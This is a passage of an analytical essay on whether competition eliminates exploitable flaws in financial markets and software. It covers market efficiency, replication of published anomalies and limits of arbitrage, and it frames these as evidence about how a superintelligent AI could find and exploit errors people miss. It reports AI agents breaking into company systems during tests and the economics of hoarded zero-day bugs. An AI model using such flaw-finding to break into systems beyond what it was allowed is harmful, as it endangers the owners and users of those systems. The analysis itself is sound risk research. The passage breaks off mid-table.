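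A trader doesn't need detailed forecasts, though. Suppose a system correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall 51 per cent of the time, winning or losing $1 on each bet. After 10,000 independent bets, its expected profit is $200, give or take about $100. After a million bets, it is $20,000, give or take about $1,000. The system makes money steadily if trading costs less than 2 cents a bet, even though almost all the movement in these prices is unpredictable. The statistics of a chaotic system are also sometimes predictable when its path is not. A trader who knew only how widely a price would swing could profit from options, contracts whose value depends partly on the size of such swings. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence could find patterns that people have missed.

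So unpredictability limits a searcher's accuracy much more than its profit. But it does undermine the assumption that a system a thousand times more capable would predict prices nearly a thousand times better.

Noise also makes real patterns hard to learn. A century of monthly prices contains 1,200 observations. Over that century, a rule that was right 51 per cent of the time would make on average 24 more right calls than wrong ones, while a worthless rule could easily make 35 more by luck. However intelligent, a searcher with only those 1,200 numbers could not reliably tell the two rules apart. A more capable searcher could use other evidence, such as minute-by-minute prices or the accounts of thousands of companies, but for slow patterns in the whole market it would have the same short history as everyone else.

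### How much superiority the worry requires

The Arbital entry argues that corporations are not superintelligences, partly because outsiders can often see a company's mistakes before the company corrects them. A commenter raised a different objection, that efficiency is enough to establish many interesting results about superintelligence but very few arguments depend on it. A system that is efficient relative to people is roughly one that is smarter than them in every way, whereas people who worry about AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter saw no sudden change in either the danger or the economic value of AI at the point where it becomes better at everything.

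A participant replying in the same discussion conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. The participant still defended the idea of efficiency as a quick answer to predictions that a very capable AI will follow a plan when a person can already think of a better one. Such predictions assume that the AI will overlook something a person has noticed.

The commenter is right about exploitable flaws in markets. To profit from a mispricing, a system only needs to predict one error that other traders can't, even if it is worse than they are at everything else. The tenth trader in the price-gap example might understand nothing about the companies whose shares it trades. Markets could therefore stop being efficient relative to AI systems long before those systems are efficient relative to people.

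A system with such a narrow advantage would make predictable errors of its own. If it always bought in the same way after the same signal, traders who didn't know the signal could still learn to recognise its orders and buy just ahead of it, which would make it pay more for every share. Only a system that was efficient relative to the other traders could count on never losing money to them this way.

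## The view that markets are an exception among real-world systems

For many prices, someone who spots an error can't make money from it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the housing market of an imaginary town called Boomville. It has 100,000 houses, and about 10,000 of them came up for sale in the past year. Twenty thousand optimists believe that prices can only go up. Ten thousand hedge fund managers think the local shale-oil business may collapse and pull house prices down.

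The managers can't push the price down by short selling, as they would with shares, because nobody can borrow a particular house, sell it, and buy back an identical one later. They can only decline to buy, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. The price is predictably too high, but the managers can't profit from knowing this. If a house were obviously too cheap, any of them could buy it. Boomville can therefore have many overpriced houses but few underpriced ones, and a newcomer will find it easy to lose money there and hard to make any. Its prices are inefficient but inexploitable, like the price patterns in Fama's filter tests, which trading costs made unprofitable to exploit.

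Start-ups have the same problem. Color Labs, a photo-sharing company, raised $41 million, including $20 million from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Practically everyone on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, predicted that it would fail. It did, and its 20-person team went to Apple for $7 million. The forum's readers couldn't profit from being right, because nobody could short a private start-up. They also risked nothing by being wrong, and people who predict failure for every start-up will be right about most of them. Color Labs is therefore stronger evidence that such errors can last than that onlookers can reliably spot them.

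In Yudkowsky's third case, the same bet had different prices on two markets. At one point before the 2016 US presidential election, a contract paying $1 if Hillary Clinton won cost 60 cents on PredictIt, an American prediction market. Prices on Betfair, a bigger international market, implied that she had an 80 per cent chance. Someone who bought Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Donald Trump on Betfair for 20 cents would have paid 80 cents for a nearly certain dollar.

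PredictIt, however, took 10 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of withdrawals, and limited each bet to $850. If Clinton won, the fees would cut the 20-cent profit to about 11 cents. Unless Yudkowsky could deduct the stake lost on Betfair, income tax of about 37 per cent on his PredictIt winnings would have come to slightly more than those 11 cents. US law also restricted his access to foreign prediction markets, and he estimated that buying Clinton on PredictIt alone would earn him little more than $30 on average. He thinks that without these rules other traders would have taken the free money first and the two prices would have matched, so it would be a mistake to complain that the rules kept him from it.

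A superhuman forecaster would face the same obstacles, because knowing exactly how overpriced a house is doesn't make it easier to short. Errors like these are therefore of little use to an AI system used to make money. But they show that a system can be full of errors even though nobody is getting rich from them.

### Errors that nobody is paid to correct

Yudkowsky calls a system adequate if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to turn one resource into another, such as research money into better health. Inexploitability concerns a single resource. A system is inexploitable in money if you can't find a strategy that would knowably earn you much more than the people already competing for money in it. Medicine, for example, can be inexploitable in money and still inadequate at producing health.

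His example is his wife's seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, and Yudkowsky wondered whether far more light would work better. He found no trial of this online, so he hung well over a hundred LED bulbs around the apartment, and he reports that this mostly cured her. A collection of papers he bought later didn't seem to mention such a trial either. One patient with no comparison is very weak evidence that the treatment works, but his failure to find a trial is some evidence that nobody had published a test of a fairly obvious idea.

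He explains such gaps with a toy model of academic research. Researchers will take on any project that promises at least two citations per working day, and funders will pay for any project that brings them enough prestige. A project that would save many lives but earn few citations and little prestige doesn't happen. A few researchers who stop caring about citations still can't get funding, and a few funders who stop caring about prestige still can't find researchers. Everyone competes as hard as traders do, so an outsider whose only advantage is being better at saving lives can't easily enter the field.

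Companies also leave known mistakes in place. Arbital notes that share prices often rise as soon as a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had for years regarded as a mistake. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion under its present chief executive and would be worth $12 billion under a better one, but nobody expects a change. The shares correctly sell for $10 billion in total, so knowing that the chief executive is bad doesn't help anyone trade. An investor with $100,000 of shares would gain $20,000 from a replacement but can't bring one about.

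Some investors can make money by correcting such mistakes. An investor with 5 per cent of this company would gain $100 million, and some funds specialise in buying large stakes and campaigning for changes in management. But the other shareholders would get 95 per cent of the gain without doing any work, so a campaign makes sense only for a big mistake and a big investor, and smaller mistakes can last for a long time.

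Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. The people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from it. The people who know something may be unable to convince those who would have to act on it. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, as with the researchers and funders above. He also warns that anyone who relaxes their standards can tell a story like this about almost anything. For example, people often mock hedge fund managers as stupid but still can't double their own money by trading the shares of large American companies.

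### Five conditions for competition to remove a flaw

These cases suggest five conditions under which competition should remove a flaw. Heavily traded shares meet all five fairly well, although the costs and risks of trading can still allow some pricing errors to persist.

1. Finding the flaw pays. A trader who discovers that a share is too cheap keeps the profit. In medical research, someone who discovers that brighter lamps help may get a publication, while most of the benefit goes to patients.
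2. Many people can enter. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share that looks cheap. If a central bank sets the wrong interest rate, thousands of economists may see the error, but only the bank can change the rate.
3. Using the flaw repairs it. Each purchase of a cheap share pushes its price up. In software, a break-in leaves the flaw exactly as it was.
4. Feedback is fast. A trader with a bad method for predicting the next hour's prices soon runs out of money, and one with a good method soon has more to invest. Engineers who maintain flood defences may wait decades for the flood that reveals a weakness. (Shares also do badly on this condition when an error takes years to correct.)
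5. The gain can grow. A fund can apply a successful rule to thousands of companies and put millions of dollars into many of them, so it can afford to hire people to look for such rules. On PredictIt, the $850 limit meant that even perfect foresight about one contract wasn't worth a professional's time.

A newcomer's possible gains depend on which condition fails. If only the central bank can act on an error, a newcomer can't exploit it, however clever. If finding flaws brings too little reward, many may remain for a searcher that needs very few resources or has goals other than money and prestige. Yudkowsky's light bulbs are a harmless example. An AI system with unusual goals might similarly be pursuing something people had never competed for.

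The worst case is a flaw that survives being used, like the Q\*bert trick. Software has many flaws of this kind.

### Software bugs survive being used

The LessWrong critic of Gwern's story extended the competition argument from markets to software. The critic argued that a large share of the world's brainpower and computing power already goes into looking for bugs in common processors and in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. In the critic's view, new discoveries such as Spectre, a design flaw in many processors, turn out to be minor and hard to use profitably, so the remaining bugs should be marginal.

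A commenter replied that a whole legal branch of the security industry finds bugs and turns them into weapons, and that no comparable economic force repairs them. Its customers, intelligence agencies and governments, pay for zero-days, which are bugs that the software's makers don't know about. These bugs stay unfixed because nobody tells the makers. *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, an older post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes the same trade. It mentions a hacker who received $250,000 from an American government contractor, a story that Schneier didn't believe at first but later accepted.

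The commenter added that a program that can break into a system may not be able to repair it as easily, and that the defenders may not have the program. The critic answered that attackers still compete with one another, so somebody has already taken every easy opportunity.

The critic is partly right, because rivals can make a bug less valuable without repairing it. Suppose a secret bug earns each user $1,000 a day, and each user has a 1 per cent chance each day of exposing it, after which the software's maker repairs it at once. A lone user can expect to have the bug for about 100 days and earn about $100,000. If ten people use it, they can expect it to last about 10 days and earn each of them about $10,000.

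But the ten attackers together still take about $100,000. In the price-gap example, nine competing traders made only $90 between them, while a lone trader made $250. Competition among attackers mostly divides the total rather than reducing it. The attacker example also assumes that attackers are careless and repairs are instant. An intelligence agency that uses a bug twice a year against carefully chosen targets might keep it for a decade.

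The number of bugs found in 2026 suggests that earlier searches had not come close to finding them all. The Linux kernel's security mailing list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Many were duplicates, but most described real bugs. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reports that Microsoft fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, 112 of them critical in September alone. These bugs were found even though Linux and Windows are among the most heavily searched programs in the world.

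The number of bugs doesn't measure how much damage they could do, and most of these may well be minor. But in 2026, AI agents under test entered real companies' systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) and CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Anthropic said its models had used only basic techniques, and two of the three companies they entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

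This counts heavily against the critic's claim that vulnerable machines are already either infected or patched. It is weaker evidence about whether the bugs left in the Linux kernel are minor, because the models in Anthropic's cases didn't need subtle bugs. A technically trivial weakness can still let an intruder into a whole company. Perhaps human attackers had never thought the organisations in these cases worth the trouble. In that case, the weaknesses were like the small price gaps that survive in markets because searching for them costs more than they are worth, and cheaper search would expose many more.

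### Whether defenders can buy the missing repairs

Defenders can try to create the incentive that software lacks, for example with a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a flaw to the people who can repair it. In the example above, a selfish attacker who alone knows about a bug would report it for anything over $100,000. If ten attackers know about it, about $10,000 is enough. More searchers therefore reduce the bounty that defenders need to offer, so competition can help defenders even when using a bug doesn't repair it.

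AI tools have greatly increased the number of people who can find the same bug. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, complained that people kept running the same tools on the same code and reporting the same results. He wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". If so, a hoarded bug can lose its value at any moment. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asks whether those hoarding bugs will now hurry to use them. Anthropic prompted the question by claiming that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company planned to help 40 partner organisations patch them.

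Torvalds's remark applies only to bugs that widely available tools can find. A company with a much better model than everyone else's could still find secret bugs, just as the tenth trader could see a price gap that the other nine couldn't.

Easier bug-finding has also damaged bounty programmes. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced the end of their bounty programme in January 2026 because of a flood of pointless AI reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers many shared programs, also stopped paying rewards. Bounties pay people to find bugs, but these projects now lack people to check the reports and write the repairs.

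AI can also write repairs, which may be the defenders' best reply. By November 2026, AI-written fixes accounted for most of the progress in the latest Linux kernel, and in one part of it they outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Torvalds thought the surge of patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). A decline could mean that few bugs are left, which would be good news, or only that few are left that current tools can find, in which case a better model could start another surge.

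A repair also has to reach the machines that need it. Once a patch exists, the blogger dshr (2026) explains, the makers of every product that contains the software have to test the patch and add it to their own updates. Administrators of important systems then have to test the updated product before they install it. In dshr's view, AI language models help with none of this. Companies can shorten some of the delay by changing their policies. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs.

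Defenders have traditionally relied on secrecy to protect users during the delay. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes two ways of doing this. Most of the industry reports a bug privately and gives the maintainers time to repair it, often 90 days, which is safe only if nobody else finds the bug in that time. Linux developers tend to repair it immediately without drawing attention to it, hoping that nobody will notice one change among thousands. This is safe only if no attacker has a program that reads every change.

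The Linux Foundation and a group of companies have since launched Akrites, a joint effort to handle the large number of vulnerabilities while keeping them confidential until they are repaired. Jonathan Corbet, a veteran writer on Linux, doubts that this can work for bugs that AI models find, and suspects that the secrecy may just slow the repairs down. Publishing every bug immediately is also risky, because it tells attackers about bugs on machines that nobody has updated yet. When traders correct a share price, it changes immediately for everyone who trades the share, but a software bug remains on each machine until the owner installs the repair.

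## Do market anomalies disappear once they are known?

Economists have published hundreds of anomalies, or unexplained patterns in share returns, in enough detail for anyone to trade on them. If competition removes exploitable flaws, these patterns should shrink once traders read about them. Many do, but a pattern that appeared by chance would also vanish, even if nobody traded on it. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many of the patterns were real before they can tell how well competition removes flaws.

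### How searching old data produces false finds

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on past data. Like Feldt's aircraft simulator, it has flaws that a search can exploit. Its prices are fixed, so even large simulated trades don't move them, and λ, from the price-gap example, is zero in a backtest. The historical record is also short, so some worthless strategies happen to fit it. A program that searches for the best backtest will find those strategies for the same reason that Feldt's search found the overflow.

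Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over T years typically differs from zero by about 1/√T, or 0.45 for five years of data.

Suppose someone tests 1,000 worthless and unrelated strategies on five years of data and keeps the best. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected Sharpe ratio is 3.24/√5, or about 1.45.

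| Worthless strategies tried | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best, over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 |

With a volatility of 10 per cent a year, a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 means earning 14.5 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, but the winning strategy will actually earn nothing above that rate. More data helps only slowly, since it would take ten and a half years of data to bring the expected best Sharpe ratio among 1,000 strategies down to 1. In practice people mostly test variations on a few ideas, which gives them fewer independent chances to be lucky, so the inflation is smaller than in the table.

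*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of versions of a strategy is enough to produce an impressive backtest. According to the paper, analysts and academics rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot correct for the search. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) note in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can easily try millions or billions of variations. AI may add to the problem. Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* that cheaper analysis can create false signals.

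In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues at Quantopian tested how well backtests predict later results, using 888 trading strategies that people had developed on the company's online platform. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later results ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. On every performance measure they used, a strategy's backtest explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in later results. For annual returns the correlation was negative, so strategies with better backtests tended to do slightly worse afterwards.

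Eight months is a short time to judge a strategy, and even backtests without overfitting would have predicted performance over those months badly. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios typically differed from their average by 0.5, five-year backtests without overfitting would have explained about 8 per cent of the variation in Sharpe ratios over the next eight months. The observed figure is well below that, so overfitting probably did matter, but much of the poor prediction was due to noise.

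Professionals' strategies also do worse in live use than in backtests. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted, in which the median strategy's performance fell by 73 per cent. Luck may have inflated the backtest results, or other traders may have copied the strategies, but comparing backtests with live results isn't enough to determine which.

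### How many published anomalies were real

Academic researchers have searched for anomalies on a huge scale, often in the same American share prices. To decide whether a pattern is more than luck, they usually compute a t-value, which is the average return divided by the typical error in that average. It equals the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. By convention, a t-value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, and a worthless pattern has about a 5 per cent chance of producing one. Among 1,000 worthless patterns, the highest t-value averages 3.24, well above that threshold.

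Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, retested 452 anomalies and found that 65 per cent failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to allow for the number of patterns tested, 82 per cent failed. Among anomalies related to trading frictions, 96 per cent failed to reach even the lower threshold.

Hou and his colleagues had limited the influence of very small companies. When they repeated their tests on the periods that the original studies covered and gave tiny companies full weight, the failure rate fell from 65 to 43 per cent. So some of the anomalies that failed do appear in the data, but only among companies too small for anyone to invest much money in.

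Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, finding that 82.4 per cent of anomalies replicate. They explain step by step why their figure differs from that of Hou and colleagues.

| Change in method | Share of anomalies that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more anomalies, different ways of building portfolios | 55.6% |
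| Leave out patterns that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Test the return beyond what market risk explains | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for testing many patterns | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a joint statistical model | 82.4% |
| Apply the joint model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

It is clearly reasonable to leave out patterns that nobody had claimed to find. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov (2023) traced the 452 anomalies on the same list to 240 company characteristics, only 118 of which had clear support in the original papers.

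The other big step, from 61.3 to 82.4 per cent, comes from testing a strategy's alpha, as Jensen and colleagues did, instead of its raw return, as Hou and colleagues did. Alpha is the part of the return that remains after subtracting what the capital asset pricing model predicts. In that model, a share's expected return depends only on its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the whole market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent.

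If the market earns 6 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, the model predicts 3 per cent for shares with a beta of 0.5 and 9 per cent for shares with a beta of 1.5. Suppose both groups actually earn 6 per cent. A strategy that buys the first group and sells the second short earns nothing, so it fails a test of raw returns. But the model predicts that the strategy will lose 6 per cent a year, because it tends to lose money when the market rises, so its alpha is 6 per cent. An investor who adds an equal amount of the market index removes the market risk and earns 6 per cent a year. Jensen and colleagues point out that the earlier study counted a real low-beta anomaly of this type as a failure, even though the theory behind the anomaly predicts a low raw return.

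Their joint model starts by assuming that every alpha is zero, which pulls each estimate down. It also counts similar anomalies as evidence for one another. For example, researchers have proposed many ways to compare a company's share price with its accounts, and if most of these comparisons predict returns, the next one is more believable. The two effects cancelled out in their data. Adjusting for journals' preference for strong results lowered the replication rate only slightly, to 81.5 per cent, or 79.8 per cent in a more cautious version.

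Kelly and Pedersen both work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm with a stake in whether patterns like these are real. They and Jensen have published their data and code, so others can check the result.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Jensen and colleagues have the better test of whether a pattern was more than luck, since an investor can cancel market risk cheaply. But a positive alpha may still compensate investors for some other risk, as the joint hypothesis problem implies. Both studies also average over decades of data, so a pattern that stopped making money after 1995 could pass either test.

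### What happened after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff used dates to separate the effect of luck from that of competition. They took 97 characteristics that peer-reviewed studies had shown to predict returns, such as a company's size or its recent share performance. For most characteristics, they ranked all shares each month, bought the top or bottom fifth, whichever the original study had found to do better, and sold short the other.

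Each anomaly's history then falls into three periods. The first is the period the original researchers studied, which lasted about 27 years on average. The second is the gap of nearly five years between the end of their data and publication. The third runs from publication to 2013. Luck can inflate returns only in the first period, because the researchers chose the pattern by looking at that data. During the gap, most traders have not yet read the paper. After publication, they can read it and trade on it.

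McLean and Pontiff estimated the equation

R = a + b₁S + b₂P + e,

where R is an anomaly's return in a given month and a is that anomaly's own average return in the original data. S equals 1 during the gap and 0 otherwise, P equals 1 after publication and 0 otherwise, and e is the unexplained remainder. If the anomalies had been pure luck, b₁ and b₂ would both cancel the original return completely. If they had all been real errors that nobody noticed until publication and everyone corrected afterwards, b₁ would be zero and only b₂ would cancel it.

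The average anomaly returned 0.582 per cent a month in the original data, or about 7 per cent a year. The monthly return was 0.150 percentage points lower, a fall of 26 per cent, in the period between the end of the original data and publication. After publication it was 0.337 points below the original level, a fall of 58 per cent, which left about 3 per cent a year before trading costs. The difference between the two falls, 32 percentage points, is McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of investors who "learn from the paper and begin to trade on that strategy", as McLean put it in Fortune (2012).

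If some traders learned of the pattern early, for example from a draft, their trading would account for part of the 26 per cent, and the 32 points would be a lower bound. McLean and Pontiff statistically rejected both the hypothesis that returns stay the same after publication and the hypothesis that they disappear entirely.

Trading also became much cheaper over these decades, which might have reduced all anomalies, published or not. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared published and unpublished anomalies within the same month, so that anything affecting all of them equally would not affect the comparison. They still found a 53 per cent decline after publication.

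They also found signs of this trading. Traders acting on a paper would sell short the shares it identifies as overpriced. In the original data, short sellers had borrowed more of the overpriced shares than of the underpriced ones, by 0.14 per cent of shares outstanding. After publication this difference grew by 0.32 percentage points, and trading volume in the affected shares also rose.

Before publication, an anomaly's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished anomalies and had no detectable relation to those of published ones. After publication, they began to move with the returns of other published anomalies and lost nearly all their connection to the unpublished group. We would expect this if the same funds had started buying and selling all the published anomalies at the same times.

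These results also help with the joint hypothesis problem. Cochrane has argued that if an anomaly rewards investors for taking a risk, publicity should not reduce it, because investors who hear about it still won't want the risk. A decline after publication therefore suggests that prices had been wrong. This isn't conclusive, since publicity might attract investors who mind the risk less.

The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages. In a 2013 draft with 82 characteristics, McLean and Pontiff estimated declines of about 10 per cent in the gap before publication and 35 per cent after it, and the 10 per cent decline could have been chance. The 25-point difference between the two was close to the later estimate of 32. One exception to the average decline is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, which gave higher returns in the years after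 its discovery was published in 1993.

Other studies attribute different shares of the decline to luck. Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts studied 36 American anomalies based on company accounts and found that the average alpha was about 60 per cent lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. Traders who learned from a paper can't have reduced returns decades before it was written, so Linnainmaa and Roberts blamed luck. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann, however, estimated that luck had inflated the original returns by only about 12 per cent. The two studies used different anomalies and methods, and the share due to luck remains unsettled.

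### The decline is mostly American

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 national stock markets from 1980 to 2015 and found a reliable decline in returns only in the United States. Returns there fell by 38 per cent after the original sample and 62 per cent after publication, roughly what McLean and Pontiff had found. If traders all over the world read the same journals, anomalies should have shrunk in the other 38 markets too.

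Foreign data provide another way to estimate luck. Most researchers had found their anomalies in American data, so a pattern that arose there by chance should not appear in other countries. Jacobs and Müller found that returns in the major foreign markets, measured after the original samples had ended, were about two-thirds as large as the original American returns. If the true patterns are equally strong in every country, luck explains at most about a third of the original returns. American returns fell by 62 per cent after publication, so other traders presumably removed at least 29 percentage points, close to McLean and Pontiff's estimate of 32. But if the true patterns were stronger in America, luck would explain less of the original returns and traders would have removed more.

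*Anomalies Abroad* (Lu, Stambaugh and Yuan, 2017) supports the view that many anomalies are real. The researchers chose nine prominent American anomalies in advance, so they could not search the foreign data for patterns that happened to work. They found all nine in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders keep markets separate, which would explain why traders correct an error in New York but leave the same error alone in Frankfurt. When they looked only at large companies, or at anomalies that had been about equally profitable everywhere, they sometimes found that profits declined in the major foreign markets too, though usually by less than in the United States. Publishing a flaw therefore removes it only if enough traders can act on it cheaply in the market where it exists, and apparently too few could do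 so outside the United States.

Competition seems to have almost eliminated a well-known pattern, the jump in a company's share price when it joins the S&P 500. Funds that copy this index of large American companies have to buy the new member's shares whatever the price, and this buying used to cause the jump. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon have documented how the jump faded, even though far more money now follows the index. Traders who expect a company to join can buy its shares early and sell them to the funds, which spreads the rise over a longer time and makes it smaller. Some of the change may have another cause. When a company moves up from an index of medium-sized companies, funds that copy that index have to sell its shares just as S&P 500 funds have to buy them.

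### What is left after trading costs

The return of 3 per cent a year that McLean and Pontiff found for anomalies after publication does not account for trading costs. A buyer who trades immediately pays slightly more for a share than a seller who trades immediately receives, and the difference is called the bid–ask spread. Chen and Velikov examined 204 anomalies and deducted half the spread each time a strategy bought or sold shares. They also adjusted each strategy's trading to keep its costs low.

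| Returns included | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Original sample, before costs | 0.68% |
| Original sample, after costs | 0.44% |
| After publication, after costs | 0.09% |
| After publication and after 2005, after costs | 0.04% |

The average profit of 0.04 per cent a month comes to $400 on a million dollars. This is probably too high, because it leaves out price impact and the fees for borrowing shares to sell short. Chen and Velikov cite estimates that short selling alone costs 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a month, which would turn the average profit into a loss.

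A few strategies could still be excellent even if the average return is near zero, so Chen and Velikov looked at an anomaly stronger than 90 per cent of the others. In the original data, it returned 1.27 per cent a month before costs. For the period after both publication and 2005, they expected it to return about 0.06 per cent a month after costs. The differences between good and bad anomalies in the recent data were almost indistinguishable from chance, as only 7 per cent of anomalies had t-values beyond 2 in either direction, compared with the roughly 5 per cent that luck alone would produce.

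Traders can also combine many anomalies. Before 2006, Chen and Velikov's combinations earned up to about 1.8 per cent a month after costs, but afterwards the best earned about 0.2 per cent. Several earlier studies had concluded that anomalies remain profitable after costs, and Chen and Velikov attribute most of the disagreement to those studies' use of data from before 2006.

These results fit the theory of costly search fairly well, because the patterns that remain are real but only about as large as the costs of trading on them, so investors can't profit from them. The results are also consistent with Jensen and colleagues' high replication rate, since most anomalies can have been real for decades and still be worth nothing to someone who starts trading on them today.

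Chen and Velikov don't claim that every profitable strategy has disappeared. They mention one, based on a more complex statistical model, that earned 2.1 per cent a month after costs between 1991 and 2014, although it involved trading shares in very small companies and much of that period fell before 2006.

All these studies also leave out the anomalies that matter most to a more capable searcher. A trader who discovers a lucrative pattern has good reason to keep it secret, so the published anomalies are those whose discoverers preferred publishing to trading on them, or expected the profit to be small. Their decline is good evidence that traders use up publicly known flaws, but much weaker evidence about how many flaws remain undiscovered or how long a single trader can keep exploiting one that nobody else knows about.

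### Knowing the pattern but not how much to bet

A published anomaly can be worth less than it looks for reasons other than costs. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, argue that investors who read about an anomaly still don't know how much of their money to put into it. The usual calculation of alpha implicitly assumes that they chose the ideal amount, which depends on returns that hadn't happened yet.

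An invented example shows how much the amount matters. Suppose the market earns 6 per cent a year above the risk-free rate with 15 per cent volatility, giving it a Sharpe ratio of 0.40. A newly published anomaly has earned 6 per cent with 10 per cent volatility, and its returns are unrelated to the market's. The best mixture holds each investment in proportion to its average return divided by the square of its volatility. An investor who trusts the old figures would therefore put $2.25 into the anomaly for every dollar in the market.

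After publication the anomaly earns only 2 per cent. The investor's Sharpe ratio is now about 0.39, slightly lower than if the investor had held only the market. With 75 cents in the anomaly for every dollar in the market, the Sharpe ratio would have been 0.45. The anomaly still has a positive alpha, but this investor took too much risk to benefit from it.

Gonçalves and colleagues did this calculation for 177 published anomalies, with data from 1926 to 2023. For each anomaly, they chose the mixture using only returns from before publication, then measured how it performed afterwards. Under the usual calculation, the average alpha after publication was lower than before but still far too large to be luck, with a t-value of 9.43. When they used the mixture an investor could have chosen at the time, the average alpha was close to zero, with a t-value of 0.38. They ignored trading costs, so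 this obstacle is separate from the one Chen and Velikov measured.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether investors could solve the problem by assuming in advance that a published anomaly will shrink, but the average alpha stayed close to zero. Investors could do much better if they started with the right guess about how widely alphas vary across anomalies, but estimating this from previously published anomalies overstated the variation.

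Investors who combine many anomalies and bet cautiously on each can still make money, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Quantitative funds do roughly this. But in a model by Gonçalves and colleagues, the same caution keeps these funds from trading enough to remove the anomalies completely. An anomaly can therefore persist even if every investor knows about it and trading is free.

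## Why some known mispricings persist

A trader can be certain that two prices will meet and still lose money betting on it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a simplified example. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt both offer a contract to deliver the same German government bonds on the same future date. The London contract costs 240,000 marks and the Frankfurt contract costs 245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will have made 5,000 marks by the delivery date, whatever happens to the price of the bonds.

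But the exchanges require a deposit of 6,500 marks, and they collect losses as soon as prices move. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 marks while the London price doesn't change, the trader has to pay another 5,000 marks immediately. The gap has doubled, so the trade is now more attractive, but a trader who can't raise the money has to close the position at a loss. Economists use the term limits of arbitrage for costs and risks like these, which stop traders from correcting a price they know is wrong.

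### Running out of money when prices are most wrong

Arbitrageurs, the traders who specialise in closing price gaps, mostly use other people's money. Their investors can see a loss but can't easily tell whether the arbitrageur was unlucky or incompetent. They can therefore reasonably withdraw some of their money, even though the trade's expected return is now higher than when they invested.

Shleifer and Vishny show how this affects prices. Suppose an asset is worth $100 million in total, and everyone will know this in the third period. Until then, noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, are too pessimistic about it. In the first period their pessimism would push the price down to $70 million, but arbitrageurs spend the $20 million they have and hold it at $90 million. In the second period the noise traders grow more pessimistic, and without arbitrageurs the price would be $60 million.

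Let p₁ and p₂ be the prices in the two periods and F₂ the money the arbitrageurs have left in the second, all in millions of dollars. Then

F₂ = 20 × (a·p₂/p₁ + 1 − a) and p₂ = 60 + F₂,

where a measures how strongly investors react to losses. If a is 1, the arbitrageurs lose only what the market takes from them. If a is 1.2, as in Shleifer and Vishny's own example, investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. The other rows of the table apply the same equations to different reactions.

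| How investors react to a loss | Arbitrageurs' money in period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all of it | $20 million | $80 million |
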